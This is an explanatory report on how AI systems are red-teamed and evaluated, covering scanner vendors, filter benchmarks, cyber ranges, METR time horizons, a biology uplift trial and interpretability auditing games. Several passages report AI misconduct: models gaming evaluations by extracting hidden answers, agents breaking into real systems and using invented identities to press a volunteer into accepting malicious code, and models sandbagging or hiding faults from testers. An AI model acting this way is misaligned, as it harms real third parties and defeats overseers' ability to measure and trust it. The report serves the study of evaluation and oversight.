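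Brokman and colleagues ran four free scanners against four models, using about 5,000 attack prompts, and labelled more than 1,000 of the replies by hand. In the worst case, garak had a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. Giskard and PyRIT, which use language models to judge whether an attack succeeded, were more reliable. But garak's attacks were the most effective of the four, so anyone who chose a scanner only for its judge would have missed some of the best attacks. The tests date from 2024, and newer versions of garak and PyRIT have come out since.

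Comparing two vendors' rates is harder still. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. They find that red-teaming studies commonly compare mismatched quantities, much as if a medical study compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. One vendor might count the share of attempts that succeed, and another the share of goals achieved at least once in 100 attempts. If both tested the same Porter, the first could report 1% and the second 63%.

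The mix of attacks also matters, since a vendor could halve its success rate by doubling its library with attacks that never work. Chouldechova and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, want testers to define what counts as success, which harmful requests they care about, and what resources the attacker has. Without those details, the bank can't use the rate to judge whether Porter is safer than a rival product or has improved since last year.

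### What buyers ask for

The bank's head of security probably worries that a stranger could control Porter through an email, or that Porter could show a customer's data to the wrong person. A regulator might later ask what the bank did to prevent this. The vendors' products closely match these worries. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, it listed prompt injections, jailbreaks, data leaks, tool misuse and agents that break company policy as the risks to test for, and promised records to help clients document their testing. F5 presented CalypsoAI's audit logs partly as a way to meet European data-protection and AI rules. Anaconda, a software company, bought Enkrypt AI in August 2026 for its security, governance and compliance features, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

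Vendors use a common checklist from OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its list of the most serious security risks in web applications. Prompt injection is first on its 2025 list for applications built on language models, and the disclosure of sensitive information is second. The list also includes excessive agency, which means giving a system more power than its job requires, such as Porter's freedom to send mail unasked. A separate OWASP list covers AI agents. Cisco's *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024) says that Robust Intelligence maps its tests to OWASP and to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Dreadnode maps its findings to OWASP and to a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

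A common checklist helps the bank compare what two vendors cover, and its auditors will recognise the headings. But a tick beside "prompt injection" shows only that the vendor tried some injections, whether five or 50,000. The 2025 list also has no entry for whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when its input looks like a test. The bank couldn't do much about either problem, apart from choosing another model.

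Vendors test products more than models, mainly because their clients can fix products and a tester needs only black-box access and a copy of the application to attack one. Many companies use AI, but only a handful of labs would pay for a deep study of a frontier model. A finding about the model itself may also go out of date when the lab updates it, even if the client has changed nothing.

The division is weakening as companies give AI agents more to do. Otto describes agents that hold valid credentials and use approved tools but still ignore instructions or claim to have completed work they didn't. Labs would class some of this as misalignment. A vendor can look for it without access to the model's internals by comparing the agent's report with what happened.

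### Who owns the testers

Protect AI, which Gillespie and colleagues named as a vendor in 2024, belonged to Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, by the following summer. When Palo Alto Networks (2025) completed the purchase, a partner welcomed the chance to "rely on a single vendor" for scanning models, automated red teaming and protection at runtime. Other startups have been sold for much the same reason. The buyers' own announcements give these dates:

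| Startup | Buyer | What the buyer announced |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco, already an investor | Completed 24 September 2024 |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Agreed 28 April 2025, completed 22 July 2025 |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | Agreed September 2025, for $180 million |
| Lakera | Check Point | Agreed 16 September 2025, to close by the end of the year |
| SPLX | Zscaler | Acquired by 3 November 2025 |
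| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Agreed 9 March 2026 |

Only F5's announcement gives a price. Frontier Enterprise's *F5 wraps up US$180M acquisition of CalypsoAI* reports that the deal has since closed. Agent Security Index describes Promptfoo as part of OpenAI.

These deals are a small part of the security business. SecurityWeek counted 426 mergers and acquisitions in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight the year before. In November 2026 CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode and Fiddler. Dreadnode's price was $95 million and Fiddler's was $400 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Otto cites. Dreadnode attacks AI systems before companies deploy them, while Fiddler mostly records and explains what agents do after deployment. The prices reflect many things besides how useful the products are, but CrowdStrike evidently expects companies to pay for monitoring their agents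 as well as testing them.

A security company that sells both a scanner to test AI systems and a filter to protect them has a conflict of interest. An alarming scan helps it sell the filter, and a good retest makes the filter look worth buying. The company may also have trained the filter on the same attacks that the scanner uses, which would make the retest too easy. A customer can protect itself fairly cheaply by having a different firm do the retest.

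OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises a different problem, because OpenAI now owns tools that clients can use to compare its models with those of its competitors. OpenAI says that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trust these tools. Six months before the purchase, F5 had quoted the consultancy Gartner as saying that businesses must stay independent of any single model provider. F5 had a commercial interest in that advice because it was selling a product that did not come from a model provider.

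OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source version, and Agent Security Index lists a new release seven months later, on 25 October 2026. Anyone can read the code, so a crude bias would be hard to hide, and the licence lets a rival copy it and develop it independently if OpenAI loses interest or starts to favour its own models. It would be harder to notice if OpenAI's staff were slower to add attacks that make OpenAI's models look bad, because the code shows only the attacks they have added. OpenAI also plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents, and clients who test their agents there will rely on OpenAI for the agents, the platform and the test.

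A second scanner would help, but the main alternatives belong to companies that sell other products. Microsoft makes PyRIT, Tencent makes A.I.G, and garak connects to Nvidia's own NeMo Guardrails. One exception is Inspect, a free evaluation tool from the UK's AISI.

### Independent comparisons

Check Point says that Lakera detects more than 98% of attacks, with fewer than 0.5% false positives and a delay of under 50 milliseconds. Even if those figures are right, most of the messages the filter blocks may be harmless. Suppose one in every 1,000 messages to Porter is an attack. Out of 100,000 messages, the filter would catch 98 of the 100 attacks and wrongly block about 500 harmless messages, so roughly five out of six blocked messages would be harmless. A bank that loses that many genuine emails may decide to make the filter less sensitive.

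Buyers have few neutral figures to check claims like these against. Waibl and colleagues point out that one public index of 24 filters comes from a vendor whose own products lead most of its categories. The researchers, none of whom sells filters, built BELLS-O as an alternative. It compares 33 systems from 17 developers on detection, false alarms, delay and cost. The systems include Lakera Guard, Meta's Llama Guard 4, and general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers prompted to act as filters.

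The best specialised filters and the best general models both caught 93–96% of harmful requests and answers, with similarly low rates of false alarms, but the specialised filters were typically about five times faster. On jailbreaks, general models raised fewer false alarms and had higher median detection on three of the four datasets, but they were slower, and the closed frontier models cost ten to 100 times as much. The two best dedicated detectors led on prompt injection, the problem that matters most for Porter.

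On an earlier version of the benchmark, general models that were simply asked whether a request was harmful beat commercial filters. The case for specialised products is now stronger, at least for some jobs. Small differences in detection may also matter less to a buyer than running costs. Waibl and colleagues give the example of one filter that catches 95% of attacks for a dollar a call and another that catches 90% for a tenth of a cent. Screening a million messages would cost $1 million with the first and $1,000 with the second.

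BELLS-O is probably an easier test for the filters than a determined attacker would be. It leaves out attacks tuned to a particular target model, and its main moderation test uses requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Real email contains many messages in between, such as a colleague's urgent request for a list of customers. Filters may also do worse on attacks unlike those they were trained on. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tests for this by running detectors, including one of Protect AI's, on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. The bank could run a similar test by applying several filters to a year of its own old email and counting how many ordinary messages each one blocks.

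## Capability evaluation and why few organisations can do it

A bank can compare filters using only its own old email. Testing whether Porter's model could break into the bank's network by itself is much harder, because someone has to build a network for the model to attack, get the model to perform at its best, and decide what the result means outside the test. Few organisations can do all of this, although more companies sell parts of it than people often assume.

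### From a threat to a score

Evaluators start with a threat model, which describes who might do harm and how an AI would help them. AISI, for example, tests whether a model that starts with a foothold in a company's network can carry out the rest of the attack alone.

The tasks have to resemble the threat. AISI first adapted capture-the-flag challenges, public hacking puzzles in which players look for a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring a real intruder faces. So AISI began building cyber ranges, simulated networks of many machines. In the best known, The Last Ones, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a company. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

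A human baseline helps show how hard the tasks are. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute has timed experts on over a third of its smaller cyber tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. The institute has only a few timings for its six longest tasks, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview model already completes all six every time.

To elicit a model's capabilities, evaluators choose its tools and instructions and decide how long it may work. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for an attempt on a range and thinks the newest models would do better with more. Evaluators also choose what to score. If AISI counted only complete attacks, a model that always got through 20 of the 32 steps would score the same as one that never got past the first, so it also reports the average number of steps completed.

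A model's score on The Last Ones could overstate or understate the risk of a real attack. The test has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model could succeed with methods that a real company would notice. But a real attacker could step in whenever the model got stuck. Anyone who uses the score to judge the danger to a hospital has to guess the size of both effects.

### What ten runs can show

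In AISI's latest published results for The Last Ones, from May 2026, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, and a model that fails all ten may still be able to complete the attack.

Suppose a model has a chance $p$ of succeeding in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of ten failures in a row is $(1-p)^{10}$. The largest $p$ for which this is still at least 5% comes from

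$$(1-p)^{10}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/10}\approx 0.26.$$

So ten failures can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a model that succeeds about a quarter of the time.

A few successes also leave the true success rate uncertain. Three successes in ten runs are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5's earlier score on the same cyber range as 2 of 10, and the change to 3 is too small to show progress. Even the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview could be due to chance. Thirty successes in 100 runs would narrow the interval to about 21–40%.

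More runs give a more precise result only for the set-up the testers chose. If they forgot to install a tool the model needed, 1,000 failures would give them a precise estimate of its success rate without that tool, which may understate what it can do. The model may also change. No model had solved Cooling Tower until AISI received the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which solved it in 3 of 10 attempts.

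### Zero Energy

AISI has since built harder ranges, and the hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with no deliberately planted way in. The model starts without login details and has to gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

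Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The right-hand column below gives the true success rates consistent with each result at 95% confidence, assuming the runs were independent.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks | True rates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
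| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

AISI wants people to read the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). More tokens, better tools or a human helper could improve them. But some conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network, that AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, and that a router error let the models reach internal services earlier than intended.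 The results are a floor for what these models can do on this range, but may not be a floor for what they can do against a company with a good security team. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre made a similar point in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, though he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

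### METR's time horizons

METR measures how well models work on their own in units of human time. It gives a model more than 100 software tasks, which take people anything from a few minutes to a day, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a skilled person needs. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

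where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When $t=h$ the chance is one half, so METR calls $h$ the 50% time horizon. AISI uses an 80% horizon for its cyber tasks, which is stricter. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of only two. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the horizon isn't the time the model spends working. It might finish an eight-hour task in 20 minutes.

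For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It judged the model unlikely to automate AI research or to copy itself and operate outside human control. The wide range probably doesn't weaken that judgement much, since even the upper end is less than a working day.

In June 2026, the estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was highly uncertain because it depended almost entirely on how METR (2026) treated the model's attempts to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

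| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

Each way of scoring a shortcut has a fault. Counting it as a failure may underrate the model, which might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

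METR didn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That is reasonable, but when its own measurement failed, METR had to rely partly on numbers from the company it was checking.

### When a model notices the test

METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring because GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI caught it and told METR about incidents inside the company. METR therefore thought OpenAI would probably catch more serious misbehaviour too. It warned that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

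METR's reason for reassurance applies less well to the successor, GPT-6 Astra. It showed fewer faults in several of OpenAI's tests but was better at hiding them when asked to.

In a revision to Astra's system card, OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for a model's written reasoning about how someone will grade or reward it. A monitor can count such reasoning only when the model writes it down.

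Sandbagging makes low scores much less trustworthy than high ones. A model can easily fake ignorance, but it can't fake getting into a server if the testers check that it got in. The formula for ten failed runs holds only if the model was trying in all ten. To detect sandbagging, testers can train the model on a few correct answers and see whether its score rises more than that little training should produce. They can also look for earlier checkpoints that did better. Both methods need the lab's cooperation, and neither would reliably catch a model that underperformed in the same way throughout.

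### A trial with people

Some threats involve a person following a model's advice, so evaluators have to test the two together. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test in biology, a randomised trial. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. It randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

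The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, at 68.8% against 55.3%, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also got further on average, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

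This is good evidence against a very large effect in 2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Many participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded a photograph to ask what was going wrong, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

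However, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI did better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and better than some experts. In December 2025 DSIT went further and said that AI was helping non-experts do laboratory work they previously couldn't do. The computer study and the trial can both be right, since written answers don't test skills such as pipetting and keeping cells alive. DSIT's claim is harder to reconcile with the trial, and a larger trial with current models would be the best way to settle the disagreement.

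The trial might also have studied the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. This is a serious objection, because a trained biologist can spot a bad suggestion and ask a better question. But experts are harder to recruit for a trial, and success is harder to define when the work is new.

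Even a clear capability result is hard to translate into an estimate of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine that a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated this result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

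Funding came from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the three companies that made the models, and from two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers say the funders had no authority over the study's design. They registered the main outcome in advance and kept the people who judged the samples from knowing which group had produced them, so a funder would have had trouble distorting the result. There is still a strong case for independent funding, because the result suited the companies so well.

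### What a test costs

The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors argues that skilled people, particularly those who can run the operation, are scarcer than money. The post puts the cost of two well-known written biology tests at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. It proposes running large trials about twice a year alongside quicker tests of each new model, because labs won't hold a release for months. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was under way.

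Running a test can be cheap. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so all 12 came to roughly $2,000. But catching a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs, which would cost around $500,000 at that price. Some evaluators told Axios that larger cyber tests are becoming too expensive to build because they use so much computing power.

Design probably accounted for most of the cost of Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the architecture. A model solved it on the first attempt, so AISI needed a harder one.

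Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that this will keep happening and get more expensive. In their model, a question is most useful when it is about as hard as the best AI can manage. As models improve, only rarer and better-paid experts can write such questions. Private test makers also spend too little, because most of the benefit goes to other people. If $V$ is the value to society of a test with quality $B$, and $I$ is what the maker invests at cost $C$, the maker stops where

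$$\alpha\,V'(B)\,\frac{\partial B}{\partial I}=C'(I),$$

and $\alpha$, the share of the value it can capture, is less than 1. Society would want it to continue until the same equation held with $\alpha=1$. The argument is plausible, and it would justify public money for bodies like AISI. Their evidence that experts are scarce, though, comes from micro1, a company that sells expert labour and benefits from the impression.

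An evaluator also has to keep its questions secret, or the next model may learn the answers in training. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the Italian technology company noze, reports that Astra scored 100% on one cyber benchmark but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. The new version may simply have been harder, but OpenAI itself had suspected that memorisation helped with the old one.

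A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his firm had been asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark, using serious unpublished flaws. He thought that doing this responsibly meant buying zero-days at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. If the evaluator then reports the flaws so that the makers can protect their users, the flaws are no longer secret.

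One frontier AI company told Canal not to worry, because its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save money by shifting the risk to the owners of the systems it searched.

### Tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cyber evaluation, apparently to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. A few weeks earlier, METR had seen GPT-5.6 Sol cheat in a similar way, but without breaking into a real company.

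AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, while it was running seven models on two cyber ranges with internet access on so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence of real harm.

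Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, an error in the instructions made it look as if the agent could only complete the task by going out of bounds. In others, the agent had what it needed and went out of bounds anyway. AISI wasn't monitoring the evaluation in real time, and only noticed when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It can't yet say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

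The figure of 10 in 122 is also a poor estimate of how often this would happen again. The usual formulas assume that runs are independent, and these weren't. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about a third incident. Its test was meant to run without internet access, and the models were told so, but someone had misconfigured it. An invented target shared its name with a real website, and a model attacked the real site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise. The model then found login details and used them to operate the site. OpenAI (2026) says that Irregular knew of no effect beyond the site's own data. Irregular paused the evaluations and began writing guidance for other testers, according to the same report.

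A leading lab, a government institute and a specialist firm all failed to contain a cyber test within the same month, so newcomers have good reason to hesitate. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees internet access, monitoring and stopping rules with outside testers. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, which is safer but probably lowers the score, because the model can't download tools that a real attacker could. Better containment will also take staff and engineering, and small evaluators have little of either to spare.

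### Who sells capability evaluations

Some commercial vendors evaluate dangerous capabilities, and Irregular is the clearest example. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three sets of cyber tests the company ran on the model for OpenAI. The first consists of small, well-defined tasks. The second has ten long scenarios, each a complete attack, and Astra succeeded at least once on nine of them. The third, FrontierCyber, uses current software and devices with no planted flaws.

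FrontierCyber avoids much of the cost that worries Canal, since the model has to find the zero-days itself. Astra found several, including one in a widely used database, and Irregular is reporting them to the software makers. But when a model fails, there may have been no zero-day to find. Irregular's difficulty labels are also rough. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard, and Astra also did better on Hard than on Medium. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

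EquiStamp builds and runs evaluations to order. SpecterOps mostly serves ordinary security clients, but its work on Zero Energy shows that a government evaluator will buy such expertise too. Vals AI tests models on professional work such as law and finance. Its clients want to know whether a model is good enough to use, so its tests measure capability but reveal little about danger. Data companies such as micro1 only supply experts to write hard questions.

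Cybersecurity therefore has a small market, in which a lab could hire Irregular and compare the results with AISI's. Biology has far fewer independent sources than the number of published tests suggests. Scale AI, a commercial data company, published the study by Zhang and colleagues, but three of its authors, Jasper Götting, Samira Nedungadi and Seth Donoughe, work at SecureBio. Götting also led the paper that introduced the best-known virology test, and sat on the committee that settled eligibility questions in Active Site's trial. Such overlap is expected in a field with few specialists, and it isn't improper. But agreement among three studies may be less reassuring if the same people helped with all of them.

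Only Active Site has so far run laboratory trials on this scale. Earlier public studies of hands-on work were short or had ten participants or fewer. Labs rely mainly on METR to evaluate long software tasks and the automation of AI research, and METR doesn't sell its evaluations as a product. Labs depend on governments for evaluations involving nuclear weapons and other classified subjects.

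## Interpretability and other tests that need a model's internals

When a model may be sandbagging, testers with white-box access can read or change its internal activity instead of relying on its answers. In 2026 several research groups measured how much this adds to skilled questioning and often found it added little.

The argument for such access predates those measurements. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, complain that outside testing mostly amounts to "asking a machine whether it is safe". They expect evaluators with access to a model's internals to find hidden abilities and backdoors (secret triggers for bad behaviour) even in settings nobody thought to test. To do this, the evaluators would also have to be able to interpret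 those internals.

### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates it with an imaginary AI of three neurons. A researcher makes the AI think about cats in many contexts and averages its activations, which might come to (0.8, 0, 0.35). Those numbers define a direction, and a new activation that points the same way suggests that the AI is thinking about cats again. To look for lies in Porter, the imaginary email assistant, testers would find a direction $w$ that separates the activations behind true and false reports. For a new activation $h$, the probe gives the score

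$$s = w\cdot h + b,$$

where $b$ sets the point at which a score becomes suspicious. A probe goes wrong when something else also differs between the two sets of examples. If Porter's false reports were longer than its true ones, the probe might detect length.

Steering changes the activity instead of reading it. Testers run the model on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest ones, and take the difference $v$ between the activations. They add a multiple of it while the model writes,

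$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

and compare the new reply with the ordinary one. The hope is that a push towards honesty will make the model admit what it was hiding. But Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, found that steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have.

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation apart. It approximates the activation as a sum of features,

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

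where $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength, which is zero for nearly all of them. Another AI usually writes a label for each feature, so the testers get a short list of topics, such as "AI regulation". The labels can mislead. As Astral Codex Ten explains, a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, and different teams mapping the same AI reported different results. The decomposition also loses information. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), probes that predicted an AI agent's decisions about using tools did better on raw activations than on features, by every reported measure and for both models. The researchers still preferred features, because an auditor can look up what set off an alarm.

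Newer tools translate a model's internal activity into sentences. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes one from Anthropic, the natural-language autoencoder, in which one model turns an activation into a written description and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, but doesn't directly reward accuracy.

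Fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights, can expose sandbagging if training on a few correct answers raises the model's score by a suspiciously large amount. But a model that wasn't sandbagging may also improve.

### Two auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams, who don't know what it is, try to find it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes one that Anthropic ran in 2025. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, which rate a model's answers during training. Claude learned to exploit 52 invented biases, including one that favored chocolate in every recipe, and to conceal this when asked. Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. A fourth team, which could only send prompts through the developer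 interface, did not find it despite extensive efforts.

The successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, so their success is only limited evidence for the value of white-box access. Someone who searched the training data for chocolate might have found the objective without looking at activations. One of the most effective techniques, making the model write the user's next message, didn't need activations either. In that role, the model sometimes revealed what it concealed as the assistant. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders and found features that were active when the model was considering its hidden aim, even in innocuous conversations.

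AISI ran a harder game, about deliberate underperformance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on purpose and three were honest, but two of the honest models had quirks meant to look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people spent up to 160 hours trying to tell them apart using transcripts, prompts and probes for deception. It then had another 80 hours when it could also train the models. The two right-hand columns show the blue team's estimates of how likely each model was to be underperforming on purpose.

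| Model | What it was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

To win, the blue team had to give both underperformers at least a 90% probability of underperforming deliberately, and the honest models no more than 50%. It judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was an underperformer that had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked honest. Oak's performance on hacking tasks depended on whether the list of tools was indented by two spaces or four, which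 few people would think to vary.

The probes did somewhat better than reading transcripts, but double negatives caused false alarms, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. Fine-tuning worked best. Training on one correct worked example from the test restored full performance in both underperformers, although it sometimes raised honest models' scores too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend it more for removing underperformance than for detecting it. To get an accurate score, a lab can train on an example before every test without having to prove that the model was hiding ability. The example must come from the same test, since training on other tasks didn't work. A model that underperforms for its own reasons may also be harder to restore to full performance than one with a planted trigger.

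### One tool at a time

Neither game isolates what reading a model's activity adds. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to measure this with 56 models that had planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. An AI investigator could chat with each model and use one extra tool, then had up to ten guesses at the behaviour.

| Extra tool | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
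|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with another AI writing varied openings | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with another AI setting the scene | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with another AI choosing them | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to activations. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession.

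The poor results were partly due to the investigator model, Claude Haiku 4.5. When the model under investigation cheated by writing test answers into its code, sparse autoencoders picked out the format of programming problems, but Haiku didn't work out what that meant. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a more capable one might get more from the same evidence.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) suspected that white-box tools sometimes get credit for things a tester could have learned by asking the model. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some models explained the rule honestly, some gave a false explanation and some weren't trained to explain anything. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without a tool's output, and had to predict others.

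Suppose the agent already has the decisions $D$ and the model's explanation $V$. The tool's output is $W$, and $Y$ is the model's decision on a new case $X$. Zhong and colleagues prove that the most accuracy the tool can add is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)},$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about the decision beyond what the agent already knows. If an honest explanation has made the decision predictable, $I$ is close to zero and even a perfect tool can't help much.

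In the experiments, when models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they didn't, the best tools added three to five percentage points. The best tools use gradients, which measure how much the decision would shift if part of the input changed slightly. Neither sparse autoencoders nor the logit lens, which turns a middle layer's activity into the words it would predict, gave a reliable benefit. These last two probably show mostly what the input contains, not which part of it decides the answer.

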